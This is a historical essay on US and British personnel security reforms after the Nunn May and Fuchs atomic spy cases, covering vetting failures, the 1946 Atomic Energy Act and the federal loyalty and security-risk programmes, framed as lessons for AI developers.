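# Personnel security reforms after the atomic spy cases, and their lessons for AI developers

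## The atomic spies and the checks they passed

Personnel security means deciding which people may handle secrets. Between 1946 and 1954, the United States and Britain rebuilt their systems for this, largely to protect knowledge of how to make atomic weapons. The two countries had developed the bomb together during the Second World War, with Canada as a junior partner, and after the war they learned that scientists inside the project had been passing its results to the Soviet Union. The United States stopped sharing atomic information with other nations, screened its employees for loyalty and investigated atomic workers individually. Britain moved from checking names against its existing files to inquiring into people's lives. Companies that build advanced AI systems now face a related question about staff with access to their most valuable models, and the atomic reforms offer a precedent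 with a long record.

*Vetting* means checking a person's background, before or during employment, to judge whether an employer can trust them with secrets. A *clearance* is official permission for a person to see a given kind of secret information. The *need to know* rule limits even cleared people to the secrets their work requires. The physicists Alan Nunn May and Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union while working on the wartime atomic bomb project, and their cases show how each of these safeguards could fail.

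### Gouzenko and Nunn May

In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a young clerk in the Soviet military attaché's office in Ottawa, defected with about a hundred secret documents inside his shirt. According to *The Viennese Connection* (Brown, 2009), the papers pointed to a network of spies in Canada and to an atomic scientist code-named Alec, whom investigators soon identified as Nunn May. He was British, had trained at Cambridge, and had worked since 1943 at the Anglo-Canadian atomic laboratory in Montreal.

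James Chadwick, the head of the British scientific mission, wanted Canada to detain Nunn May, but the security services preferred to let him go home as planned, hoping he would lead them to a parallel network in Britain. He was due to meet a Soviet contact outside the British Museum on 7 October but did not turn up. By then Moscow knew of Gouzenko's defection, because his papers had gone to Kim Philby, a Soviet agent who ran counter-espionage against the Soviet Union at MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service.

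MI5, the domestic security service, first questioned Nunn May on 15 February 1946, and he denied everything. On the same day Canadian police seized 13 people and held them incommunicado and without charge for two and a half to six weeks, according to a civil liberties inquiry, CLAT's *This is the Report of a Fact-Finding Committee*. Five days later MI5 confronted Nunn May with the missed meeting, and he confessed. He had given a Soviet contact general information on atomic energy and two microscopic samples of uranium. His confession was the only evidence admissible in court. He pleaded guilty on 1 May 1946, and the judge sentenced him to ten years.

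MI5 had noted him at a Communist Party meeting in a pub in 1938, and Gouzenko said that some colleagues knew he was a party member and thought it irrelevant to his work. Officials tolerated such beliefs too. Kassimeris and Price (2023) found in *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* that wartime Britain put winning the war first, so it cleared a significant number of scientists with communist beliefs whom it would have refused in peacetime.

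The need-to-know rule did limit the damage, at least in part. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, kept its sites and teams apart. He noticed that Nunn May had made four visits to a Chicago laboratory in 1944, some lasting a month, and in December he asked Chadwick to reconsider the arrangement. Chadwick interviewed Nunn May and reported in January 1945 that Nunn May had learned nothing in Chicago about plutonium production and was "exceptionally reliable and close-mouthed". Chadwick was badly wrong about his character, but the separation between sites had worked better. When the head of the Montreal laboratory listed what Nunn May could have betrayed, he included full knowledge of the Canadian reactor and working experience of American ones, but no official knowledge of the plants that made plutonium for the bomb.

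Security was looser in British laboratories. At the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, where Nunn May joined the project in 1942, Brown found that people freely discussed every aspect of the work. Engelbert Broda, an Austrian chemist whom MI5 had watched as a communist organiser, joined the same laboratory on an assurance that he would work only on the less secret of its two subjects. By June 1943 a senior official was warning that the two subjects had converged and that Broda was now much closer to the more secret work. The directorate decided not to send him overseas but left him at the Cavendish.

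### Fuchs and the British clearance

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist, pastor's son and communist, fled to Britain from the Nazis in 1933. The first warning about him came in 1934, when the German consul in Bristol told the city's chief constable that Fuchs had joined the Communist Party and spoken for it in election campaigns. British officials discounted the information because it came from the Gestapo. Clement Attlee, prime minister when Fuchs was caught, told Parliament that the matter had been "looked into" and that there was no support for it (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 1950). *How atom spy slipped security net* (Reynolds, 2003), a BBC report on MI5 files newly opened by the National Archives, found no evidence that anyone had examined the tip, so the inquiry either left no written record or never took place.

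Fuchs needed a clearance in 1941 because Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist at Birmingham University and a founder of the British bomb project, wanted him as a theorist. Officials at first told Peierls not to explain the work to him. Peierls answered that Fuchs would be useless unless he knew exactly what the project was trying to do, and that there was "no half-way house", in a recollection that Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* reproduces. He had a point, since a theorist cannot calculate for a device nobody will describe to him. Once officials gave way, need-to-know restrictions no longer protected anything at Birmingham, and security there depended entirely on vetting.

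The vetting of Fuchs was thin. MI5 asked the chief constable of Birmingham whether Fuchs had attracted notice for his political activities or associates. The chief constable replied that he had not, adding that Peierls vouched for him and that Fuchs claimed only a "passive" interest in politics. Peierls was also the person who most needed to hire Fuchs. MI5 had concerns, but Fuchs got his clearance anyway.

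Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a blog essay hostile to Peierls but based partly on MI5 files, argues that Fuchs started work in May 1941, months before the formal checks were finished. Spartacus Educational cites a Soviet intelligence document that dates his recruitment as a spy to August 1941, while the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* gives 1942. If the earlier date is right, he may have begun spying before his vetting was complete.

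MI5 returned to the case in 1943 and asked much the same question as before. One of its officers, Daphne Bosanquet, thought it unlikely that Fuchs was in close touch with anyone of interest, based on a two-week check of his mail. By that January he had been in contact with the Soviet embassy for more than a year. Her colleague A. d'Arcy Hughes objected that a man described as "clever and dangerous", as Fuchs had been, was unlikely to make trouble but might well be passing information. Reynolds concludes that the security services applied the wrong test throughout. They looked for political activity in Britain, which a competent spy would have avoided, and treated Fuchs as safe when they found little of it.

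### Into the American project on a British assurance

In late 1943 Fuchs left for the United States with the British mission. Major Garrett of MI5 thought him "rather safer in America" because he would find it hard to meet communists there. Fuchs met his Soviet courier, Harry Gold, in New York, and in August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

The Americans did no vetting of their own. Groves admitted Fuchs because the British mission had assured him that British security had cleared all its members. The FBI, which was the American agency best placed to investigate Fuchs, had agreed in 1943 to stay out of the bomb project unless the Army asked for help. It received his name in March 1944, but the Army never asked it to look into him or anyone else in the mission. Some MI5 officers were uneasy about Fuchs, but the British did not tell the Americans. In 1944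 Garrett advised that it "would not appear desirable" to mention Fuchs's "proclivities" to the American authorities. MI5 was counting on distance to contain him, and Groves could not see the weaknesses in the clearance he was relying on.

### Harwell and the second American clearance

Fuchs returned to Britain in the summer of 1946 and joined Harwell, the new Atomic Energy Research Establishment, where he became head of theoretical physics. Nunn May's conviction had heightened concern about spies. Michael Serpell, an MI5 officer, wrote that year that Fuchs was no less dangerous for being quiet about his politics. Kassimeris and Price show that Henry Arnold, Harwell's security officer, raised his own concerns late in 1946 and that MI5 then kept Fuchs under surveillance for several months from January 1947, so Reynolds's claim that Serpell was ignored is too strong. MI5 also opened Peierls's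 mail until May. Neither operation found anything, in Fuchs's case because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet handlers.

The 1947 check was the most serious of the British checks. It failed because MI5 investigated him at the wrong time, whereas the 1941 and 1943 checks failed because MI5 had barely investigated him at all. MI5 found nothing in 1947, and this counted in his favour.

That November Fuchs went back to the United States, where the law now seemed to guarantee an American investigation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the FBI to investigate people who would have access to Restricted Data, a new legal category covering information on atomic weapons and fissionable material. On 22 October a British official in Washington wrote to the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that had taken over the programme, to request a clearance for Fuchs. The Commission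 granted it on 7 November without asking the FBI for an investigation or, so far as the Bureau's records showed, even a check of his name.

This was possible partly because the Act let people whom the wartime project had already admitted keep their access while investigations caught up. The FBI thought the Commission should have requested an investigation immediately. The Commission's general manager also explained in February 1950 that its policy was to accept British and Canadian clearances, just as those countries accepted American ones. The FBI could not recall any request to investigate a British or Canadian scientist. So the 1947 clearance relied on the wartime one, which relied on the British assurance, which went back to a police reply and a reference from Peierls.

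### How the codebreakers found him

During the war, Soviet intelligence officers in the United States had sent enciphered cables to Moscow, and American Army codebreakers were slowly learning to read them in a project later named Venona. *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013) recounts that in December 1946 the codebreaker Meredith Gardner read part of a 1944 cable that listed scientists at Los Alamos. Other cables described a source with the cover name REST, who had handed over a document in 1944. The FBI obtained that document, which Fuchs had written, from the Commission on 29 August 1949. A codebreakers' memorandum (AFSA, 1950) also dates his identification to August 1949.

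Authorship alone was not conclusive, and MI5 treated both Fuchs and Peierls as prime suspects, tapping their telephones and opening their mail. In September the FBI sent London the rest of its information. Fuchs's name appeared in a captured German document listing communists and Soviet agents, and in a notebook that had belonged to one of the suspects in the Gouzenko affair. His American brother-in-law had belonged to the Communist Party.

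The notebook was awkward for the British government because Canada had promptly given it to Britain. When an MP asked whether Canada had sent any warning about Fuchs in 1946, Attlee answered "No, Sir" (Hansard, 20 March 1950). The Lord Chancellor later had to correct his own denial of the press reports (Hansard, 5 April 1950). He conceded that Fuchs's name was in the notebook, in a long list, but said that only later events had given it significance. That defence is fair up to a point, since one name in a list is weak evidence, but MI5 also had the 1934 tip and the worries of its own officers.

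The cables were too secret to use in court, so the prosecution needed Fuchs to confess. He did so in January 1950 to William Skardon, an MI5 interrogator. According to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*, Fuchs refused to give a detective the technical details because the man was not cleared to hear them. Police arrested him on 2 February. On 1 March, after a ninety-minute trial, the Lord Chief Justice sentenced him to fourteen years.

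Fuchs's confession led the FBI to Gold, and through him to David Greenglass and Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Time's *Worse Than Murder* reported that the congressional committee on atomic energy judged Fuchs by far the most damaging of the atomic spies. Attlee told the Commons that "all the proper inquiries were made" at every stage and that only the methods of a totalitarian secret police could have exposed Fuchs. The surveillance of 1947 gives that claim some support, but the checks of 1941 and 1943 do not, since MI5 could have asked harder questions without using such methods.

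### Which revelations came before which reforms

Popular memory tends to treat the reforms as a response to Fuchs. The dates do not allow it.

| Date | Country | Reform | Atomic spy cases public by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1946 | United States | Atomic Energy Act: Restricted Data, FBI investigations, an end to most sharing with other nations | Gouzenko, Nunn May |
| March 1947 | United States | Presidential order setting a loyalty test for federal employees | Gouzenko, Nunn May |
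| March 1948 | Britain | Purge procedure, removing communists and fascists from work vital to state security | Gouzenko, Nunn May |
| 1950–52 | Britain | Positive vetting, an active inquiry into a person's life, views and character | Fuchs as well |
| April 1953 | United States | New presidential order widening the loyalty test to security risks of other kinds | Fuchs, the Rosenbergs |
| August 1954 | United States | Revised Atomic Energy Act, allowing more sharing with allies | Fuchs, the Rosenbergs |

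Senator Brien McMahon's original bill for the 1946 Act was comparatively open, and Wellerstein attributes its later turn toward secrecy partly to the Gouzenko spy scare. Groves leaked the Gouzenko affair to the press in February 1946. The secrecy clause entered the bill in April, and in June the House of Representatives added the FBI investigations and the death penalty for the worst offences. Groves was not much alarmed by the Canadian ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from whatever he thought really important, but the story was useful against scientists lobbying for less secrecy. The evidence of a far worse breach was in cables that nobody had yet decrypted. Gardner's breakthrough on them came four months after President Truman signed the Act, and the Army kept it extremely secret.

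The Nunn May case also led to the purge procedure of 1948, which was applied at Harwell while Fuchs worked there but did not remove him. According to Hansard for 13 December 1948, a principal scientific officer there lost his post on 20 April, less than a year after joining. Fuchs's exposure prompted Britain to introduce positive vetting, but two British diplomats, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, fled to the Soviet Union before it was fully in place.

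## Withholding information by nationality: the 1946 Atomic Energy Act

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. Its main purpose was to transfer the American atomic programme from the Army to a civilian commission, but section 10 also ended the wartime exchange of atomic information with Britain and Canada. This was the bluntest of the reforms because it screened countries rather than individuals. It kept American data from the British government however loyal a British physicist was and however thoroughly MI5 had checked him.

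### What section 10 prohibited

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) defined Restricted Data as "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the plutonium or enriched uranium that sustains a chain reaction), or using that material to generate power. It excluded only data that the Commission decided it could publish without harming "the common defense and security".

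Under the Act, an atomic fact was secret from the moment somebody discovered it until the Commission released it. This rule is usually called "born classified". Normally, information becomes secret only when an official judges it sensitive and classifies it. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the rules, the reason was that a new discovery might matter so much to national security that it needed control immediately. The rule applied to private citizens too, so a person without a clearance could in principle work something out and have no right to tell anyone. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

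In Wellerstein's less flattering account, the clause's drafters wanted the Commission to enforce secrecy but not to have the power to make things secret. After several awkward attempts, they let the law itself make everything secret and left the Commission only the power to release information. He thinks the reasoning was terrible. The drafters were not considering private discoveries, since the government then had a monopoly on most nuclear technology.

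Section 10 allowed "no exchange of information with other nations" about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards against destructive uses were in place. Read literally, this clause did not cover information about weapons, which fell under the act's criminal penalties. A person who passed on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or "to secure an advantage to any foreign nation", faced up to twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine. If the intent was to injure the United States, the jury could recommend death or life imprisonment. A person who had no such intent but had reason to believe that the data would help a foreign nation faced up to ten years.

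Under the 1946 Act, Britain was a foreign nation like any other. An American engineer who sent Restricted Data on reactor design to Harwell to help an ally would have been committing a serious crime.

Other sections of the Act barred anyone from exporting fissionable material or helping to produce it abroad, and barred the Commission from supplying it to a foreign government. Under Section 8, an international agreement could override the Act only if it was made after the Act and the Senate or Congress approved it. Britain's existing agreements with Washington met neither condition.

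### The promises it overrode

Roosevelt and Churchill made the Quebec Agreement in August 1943, after a year in which the Americans had been reluctant to let British scientists join their project. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the two countries pooled their efforts under a Combined Policy Committee. They agreed to pass nothing to third parties and not to use the bomb against an enemy without each other's consent.

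The agreement covered the war, and for the years afterwards Britain relied on an aide-mémoire that Roosevelt and Churchill wrote in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In it they promised "full collaboration" on military and civilian work until both sides agreed to stop. Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about it, and after his death it had no influence in Washington.

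In November 1945 Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, came to Washington for talks with Truman. On the 15th Truman read their joint declaration to reporters (Truman Library, 1945). It called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and scientific exchange among the three countries was to continue in the meantime. The next day the leaders signed a short private memorandum, quoted in a later U.S. State Department review, that expressed a desire for "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy".

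By the following spring the two governments were arguing over what those words meant. Attlee wrote to Truman in April 1946 that they could not mean less than a full interchange of information and a fair division of raw material. He pointed out that engineering knowledge had accumulated in the United States only because the wartime arrangements had put the big plants there. Truman refused to hand over information about the plants, according to his own account in Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*. Attlee also pressed Mackenzie King to take a strong line, but Acheson (1946) reported on 6 May, in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, that Canada would not back Attlee. Attlee appealed to Truman again on 7 June, without success.

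More than three months before the Act became law, Truman's refusal had already stopped the sharing that Britain most wanted. Congress then made it very hard for him or any successor to resume it.

### How the bill changed

War Department lawyers drafted the first atomic energy bill, known as May-Johnson, which reached Congress in October 1945. It would have let a new commission write secrecy rules much as the Army and Navy did, backed by the Espionage Act of 1917. Scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories attacked the bill as too military and too secretive, and Truman withdrew his support.

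Senator McMahon introduced his replacement bill on 20 December. It distinguished "basic scientific information", which anyone could publish, from "related technical information", whose circulation the government would restrict. Brown adds that it offered some prospect of exchanging scientific information with other countries. Wellerstein has written that the bill originally contained no secrecy provisions. This slightly overstates its openness, since it restricted technical information, but the bill was much more open than what followed.

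The distinction was already in doubt before the public had heard of any spies. At the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy's hearings on the bill on 22 and 23 January 1946, a witness named W. H. Davis said that basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". The same month Senator Johnson, a member of the committee, said he could not recall a single scientific witness who thought military and peaceful uses were separable. He said a country that made plutonium in a power reactor was most of the way to having a weapon. Groves had told the senators much the same in November 1945. If they were right, sharing industrial information meant sharing weapons information, and a law that protected one had to protect both. That is roughly the argument of the final section 10, and it did not depend on the Canadian spy case.

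Groves also opposed McMahon's bill because he thought its security provisions were weak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. He was losing the argument until February, when his leak about Gouzenko reached the press and the Canadian arrests followed.

The spy news changed the politics of the bill. Senators had already worried that the Espionage Act was too weak to protect atomic information, and *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* finds that the news "reinforced" those worries. The news also hurt the scientists' lobby. Nunn May had justified himself by appealing to a scientist's social responsibility, and Brown observes that his plea read very much like opinions in the new *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Members of the Federation of American Scientists, who had been campaigning with some success for international control, now had to explain how they differed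 from a convicted spy.

The committee then quickly made the bill more restrictive. It renamed section 10 from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information", and in April it added the Restricted Data clause and a formal role for the military. These changes satisfied the War Department and most of those who had thought the bill lax. The scientists put up little resistance. Wellerstein thinks their movement had lost its energy by then, and that they would accept almost any bill that kept the military from running everything. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June, and the House then made it even harsher.

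The record ties the spy scare closely to the Act's severity, but much less closely to the refusal to share information with allies. There were already good reasons, or at least strong motives, for that refusal.

### Why the ban covered allies

When Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King met in November 1945, several weeks after Gouzenko's defection, they all knew about the Soviet spy network in Canada, but they still promised one another full cooperation. This suggests that espionage was not the main objection to sharing with Britain.

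American officials had been reluctant to share from the start. On the day of the Hiroshima bombing, Truman announced that the government did not intend for the present to reveal the technical processes (statement reproduced in Relyea, 2017). On 10 October 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes said that he was "in closest agreement" with Groves and that it was too early to discuss international cooperation (U.S. State Department, *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy*, 1945). Byrnes and Groves also opposed the terms of the November agreement. Roitto (2015), in a thesis on British atomic policy, concludes that the Americans seem to have used their atomic lead against Britain to strengthen their own postwar position.

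Congress felt the same way. After five months of argument, the senators on the special committee agreed on one point, according to TIME's *The Congress*, which was that the United States should keep the secret, even though scientists kept telling them there was no secret to keep. The spy story was public by then, so the article is not evidence of what senators thought in December. But the committee was arguing about whether civilians or soldiers should guard the secret, and hardly any of its members argued for giving the information to Britain.

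The British had weakened their own case. In the autumn of 1945 Churchill and the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, asked the House of Commons to accept a temporary American monopoly of atomic manufacture, as TIME reported. They expected information in return, but an American senator could reasonably have thought they were content with the monopoly.

Britain's part in developing the bomb was public before Congress passed the Act. Attlee and Churchill (1945) described it on the day of Hiroshima in *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill*. That December, the physicist Leo Szilard told McMahon's own committee that British scientists had worked out in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and had alerted Washington. Yet a common explanation for the cutoff is that Congress did not know what it was breaking. A reader commenting on Wellerstein's essay reports that McMahon later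 said he would have framed the Act differently had he known how much Britain had contributed and what the two governments had agreed. Given the earlier statement and testimony, it is hard to accept that he did not know about Britain's contribution.

Roosevelt had hidden one of the agreements from his own officials. In November 1945 a British MP, Raymond Blackburn, told the Commons about a secret agreement made at Quebec in 1943, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. But in January 1947, five months after the Act became law, the administration still had to disclose the Quebec terms to the new congressional committee on atomic energy.

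Knowing about the agreements with Britain might not have made Congress more generous. The Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb. Under another arrangement, Britain was taking half the uranium from the Congo while the American programme ran short. Brown notes that these concessions displeased people who regarded the bomb as the ultimate guarantee of American security. If senators had learned of them in the spring of 1946, they might well have been more eager to withdraw from the agreements.

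The negotiations over international control also shaped the Act. In June 1946 the United States proposed that a United Nations agency take charge of uranium and all dangerous atomic work, and section 10 fitted that policy by requiring safeguards before information could be shared. Attlee had accepted a similar sequence in the November declaration. This explains why the ban was temporary on paper, but not why it made no exception for two countries that already knew a good deal of what the Act protected. By September Bernard Baruch, who was leading the American side, had told Truman that there was no prospect of agreement. The Soviet Union would not accept inspection on American terms. Britain's access to American information therefore depended in practice on a settlement that the Soviet Union could block.

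Of these explanations, the wish to keep the monopoly is the strongest. It came first, the President and Congress shared it, and it led Truman to refuse Attlee before any law obliged him to. Ignorance of the agreements removed one argument for making an exception. The spy scare silenced the people most likely to have argued for openness. Without the scare, the Act would probably have been milder and might have allowed exchanges of basic science, but it probably still would not have given Britain the plant designs Attlee wanted.

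The Soviet Union, meanwhile, already had much of what it needed. Fuchs, a member of the British scientific mission, had passed on information from Los Alamos before the Act existed, and Brown thinks this largely explains how the Soviets could test an implosion bomb in 1949. When the United States refused Attlee's requests for data, even though Britain was an ally, the Soviets already had some of the most valuable material.

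The ban may still have kept real secrets from Moscow, because two Soviet spies were working on atomic matters for Britain, though nobody in Congress knew it. Fuchs was at Harwell from the summer of 1946, and Donald Maclean, who later defected, handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington until 1948. Anything the Americans sent to Britain in those years was likely to pass close to one or both of them. But a rule about foreign nations could not stop Americans who spied, such as Greenglass, and it did not even keep Fuchs out of the United States in 1947.

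### Britain decides to build its own bomb

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers met in secret and decided to build an atomic bomb. The principal economic ministers were not there. Bevin told the meeting that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly of this new development", and his argument prevailed.

The Act was certainly one cause of the decision, though the timing makes it look like the only one. Brown links the decision to the failure of the United Nations talks and to the Act, which in American eyes had replaced all the wartime agreements. Cabinet committee minutes from 16 December 1946, which Holmes (2016) quotes in *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*, show Attlee reasoning in much this way. He primarily wanted a sound system of international control, but if that failed, Britain would not accept an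 American monopoly. The minutes also record a worry that supporting international control might spoil Britain's chances of "special privileges from the Americans", so ministers evidently still thought such privileges were possible more than four months after the Act.

But Britain had wanted its own bomb since 1941, when it became the first country to decide to acquire one. That summer Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, argued against leaving the work to the Americans. However much he trusted his neighbour, he wrote, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy". British officials began contingency plans for producing plutonium in September 1945, before Truman had refused them anything or McMahon had written his bill. According to DFAT's *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* (1946), by 3 May 1946 Attlee was showing the Commonwealth prime ministers a paper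 on Britain's own arrangements for atomic research and asking them to keep it quiet because of "delicate negotiations" with Washington.

Many in the government also believed that Britain was still a world power and had to be armed like one. American generosity would not have changed that belief. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he doubted that Britain needed to make bombs and thought it was enough to know how. Cherwell soon persuaded him otherwise, arguing that Britain should not rely exclusively on the United States.

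Britain would therefore probably have built a bomb without the Act. But the Act cut it off from American plant designs and operating experience, which would have made the bomb cheaper to build, at a time when the country was close to broke. Attempts to restore some sharing began within a year. Until they succeeded, the British programme had to rely largely on what its own scientists, including Fuchs, one of the best informed, had brought home from the wartime project.

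## Loyalty and security risk: the US programmes for federal employees

The Atomic Energy Act kept American data from foreigners. On 21 March 1947, less than eight months after signing it, Truman ordered a loyalty test for every civilian employee of the executive branch, more than two million people, whether or not they handled secrets. In 1953 Eisenhower replaced it with a test of whether the employee was a security risk.

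A *loyalty test* is a judgement on whether an employee is faithful to the government, whatever secrets the job involves. A *security risk* is a person who seems likely to leak secrets or give way to pressure, whether or not they are disloyal. For example, a patriotic official who talks too much when drunk is a security risk. Unlike loyalty, security risk depends on the job, since a communist clerk who never sees a secret paper may be disloyal but has nothing to leak.

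### Why Truman ordered the tests

The Hatch Act of 1939 already barred from federal jobs anyone who belonged to an organisation that advocated overthrowing the constitutional form of government. *The Federal Loyalty Program* (Rackow, 1961) describes how Martin Dies, chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities, gave the Attorney General a list of 1,121 people he considered disloyal. Only two lost their jobs, which many in Congress saw as a whitewash.

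Truman at first hesitated to go further because he feared for employees' civil liberties, according to the Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program*. Several advisers, including Attorney General Tom Clark, urged him to do so. In November 1946 the Republicans won control of Congress for the first time since 1931, and later that month Truman appointed a commission to study employee loyalty. *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism* (Handler, 2026) attributes the programme largely to Congress, where conservatives regarded the bureaucracy that had grown under Roosevelt as politically hostile.

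The FBI pressed in the same direction. Its director, J. Edgar Hoover, had been warning the White House about Soviet agents in the government since November 1945, when Elizabeth Bentley, a former Soviet courier, gave the bureau names. The public already knew about Gouzenko and Nunn May, but not yet about Bentley.

The spy cases gave Truman a good reason to check people who handled secrets, but the politics of 1946 explain much better why he also checked postal workers.

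### How a loyalty case worked

Under Executive Order 9835 (1947), a case began with a name check. Agencies sent the FBI the names of their existing staff, and the Bureau checked them against its records. Recruits faced a wider check that covered military intelligence files, the House committee's files, local police, schools and former employers. They could start work before this check was finished.

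Most people faced no further investigation. If the check turned up damaging information about a recruit's loyalty, investigators conducted a full field investigation, questioning people who knew the recruit. For existing staff, the head of the agency decided how much investigation was needed.

The results went to a loyalty board of at least three officials from the employee's own agency. The board had to state the charges in writing, in as much detail as the agency thought security allowed. The employee could have a hearing, with a lawyer and witnesses, but the agency could suspend them in the meantime. An employee who lost could appeal to the head of the agency and then to a Loyalty Review Board in the Civil Service Commission, whose recommendations were only advisory. These appeals sometimes succeeded. *Jason v. Summerfield, Postmaster General* records that in November 1950 the Review Board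 sided with a postal worker whom the Postmaster General had ruled against, and that the Postmaster General agreed to restore him.

Boards could also use the Attorney General's list of organisations he considered totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive. Membership in a listed organisation, or "sympathetic association" with one, counted against an employee. Membership was not supposed to decide a case by itself, but Rackow found that guilt by association occurred anyway. The Attorney General listed organisations without notice or a hearing. In 1951 the Supreme Court let some of them challenge their listing, but employees still could not.

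The order also let investigators withhold the names of confidential informants, even from the board. To do so, they had to certify in writing that secrecy was essential and supply enough information for the agency to judge the informant's reliability. The FBI had a practical reason for wanting secrecy, since an informant inside the Communist Party was useful only until the party found out.

### From reasonable grounds to reasonable doubt

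The 1947 order allowed dismissal only if the evidence as a whole gave "reasonable grounds" for believing the employee disloyal. On 28 April 1951, *Executive Order 10241* (Truman, 1951) changed the test to whether there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved".

Suppose an informant says that an employee attended communist meetings ten years ago, and five colleagues swear that she is loyal. A board might well find this too little evidence to believe her disloyal, so she would keep her job under the 1947 wording. But the board could easily still doubt her loyalty, and that doubt would be enough to dismiss her under the 1951 wording.

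The phrase had appeared in wartime civil service rules since 1942, according to the Civil Service Commission papers that Lay sent to the National Security Council (*Security Requirements for Government Employment*, 1954). Rackow attributes the phrase's return to conservative pressure in Congress and the political climate of the Korean War.

Snow, the chairman of the State Department's loyalty board, told the Secretary of State in *Report on Loyalty Security Performance* that the Department now got the benefit of any reasonable doubt. His board had found nobody disloyal under the old standard, but soon after the change it found against three people on loyalty grounds. The Department had repeatedly cleared John Service, a career diplomat, between 1945 and 1949. The Loyalty Review Board reopened his case and found reasonable doubt about his loyalty, and the Department dismissed him in 1951.

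Kutler (1986), in *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450*, concludes that the change effectively moved the burden of proof to the employee. That is fair, but employees had carried much of that burden since 1947, because they often had to disprove accusations without knowing who had made them.

### Eisenhower's order on security risks

Under a loyalty test, the government could not remove a loyal person who was careless or open to pressure. In 1950 the Defense Department asked Congress for power to deal with such people. Dan Kimball, Under Secretary of the Navy, described an employee whom the Navy had cleared of disloyalty but whose wife's family were all communists. The Navy offered him a job in another part of the country, away from the sensitive material, and he took it. Another witness, Felix Larkin, said the Department would try to find a non-sensitive job for anyone it considered a security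 risk, and would dismiss only people it could not place, such as a chemical engineer whose skills were useful only in secret work.

This was a sensible use of the idea because it tied the judgement to the job and often allowed a transfer instead of a dismissal. Congress granted the power in August 1950 to eleven sensitive agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, which had its own clearance system.

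In the 1952 election the Republicans promised to overhaul the loyalty programme. On 27 April 1953 *Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953) extended the 1950 law to every agency and revoked Truman's order. An agency could now employ a person only if this was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". Investigators had to look for unreliability, dishonesty, serious mental illness, heavy drinking, drug addiction, "sexual perversion" and anything that might expose a person to coercion. An agency could also treat debt, which was not listed, as a sign of unreliability or a source of pressure, and Time reported that debtors were among those removed. British officials later called similar problems "character defects".

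The order abolished the Loyalty Review Board, which left employees with no appeal beyond their own agency. It also made agencies reconsider employees who had been through full investigations under Truman, including those who had been cleared, unless an equally strict standard had already been applied.

"Sexual perversion" was the official term for homosexuality. Officials argued that a foreign agent could blackmail gay employees by threatening to expose them. Exposure could end a career at the time, partly because the government itself dismissed gay employees. The policy therefore strengthened the threat it was supposed to guard against, since a blackmailer would have had much less to use against employees who could keep their jobs after exposure.

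The Commission reported that 207 of the people who resigned or were dismissed in the order's first seven months had information about "sex perversion" in their files. They included 49 of the 117 people who left the State Department. The government went on to dismiss thousands of gay and lesbian employees as security risks. One of them, Frank Kameny, founded a gay rights organisation in Washington in 1961, and its members picketed the White House in 1965 to protest against the exclusion.

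Eisenhower's order also left unclear how far security risk depended on the job. It told agencies to weigh drinking and similar matters according to the job's relation to national security, but its opening required good character and complete loyalty from everyone. The Commission was unsure whether a hospital kitchen helper or a zoo attendant dismissed on such grounds counted as a security risk. In 1956 the Supreme Court ruled that agencies could use the 1950 law only against employees whose jobs affected national security.

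### The case for testing every employee

The Canadian case had shown that the Soviet Union recruited sympathisers inside other governments, and supporters of universal testing started from this fact. But it did not establish how common such people were, and Truman's order accepted that the overwhelming majority of employees were loyal.

The argument also depends on disloyal people being dangerous in any job. Truman's order called the presence of even one disloyal employee a threat to democratic processes. An agency can check people when they move into sensitive work and restrict what junior staff see, which addresses the point a defender could make that employees change jobs and junior staff sometimes see more than they should. In his dissent in the D.C. Circuit's *Bailey v. Richardson* (1950), which concerned a dismissed training officer, Judge Henry Edgerton wrote that nobody had suggested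 how disloyalty in such a job could endanger the country.

Investigators also had to recognise disloyalty, and they relied heavily on people's associations and opinions to do so. This evidence had some value, since a communist was more likely than other people to belong to a communist organisation. But many listed organisations had members who were not communists, and a careful spy would avoid them, as Fuchs had avoided open politics in Britain. Edgerton quoted questions that boards had asked about employees' reading, their Paul Robeson records and whether they entertained Black guests at home. Such questions could identify people with unconventional views, but they were a poor way to find spies.

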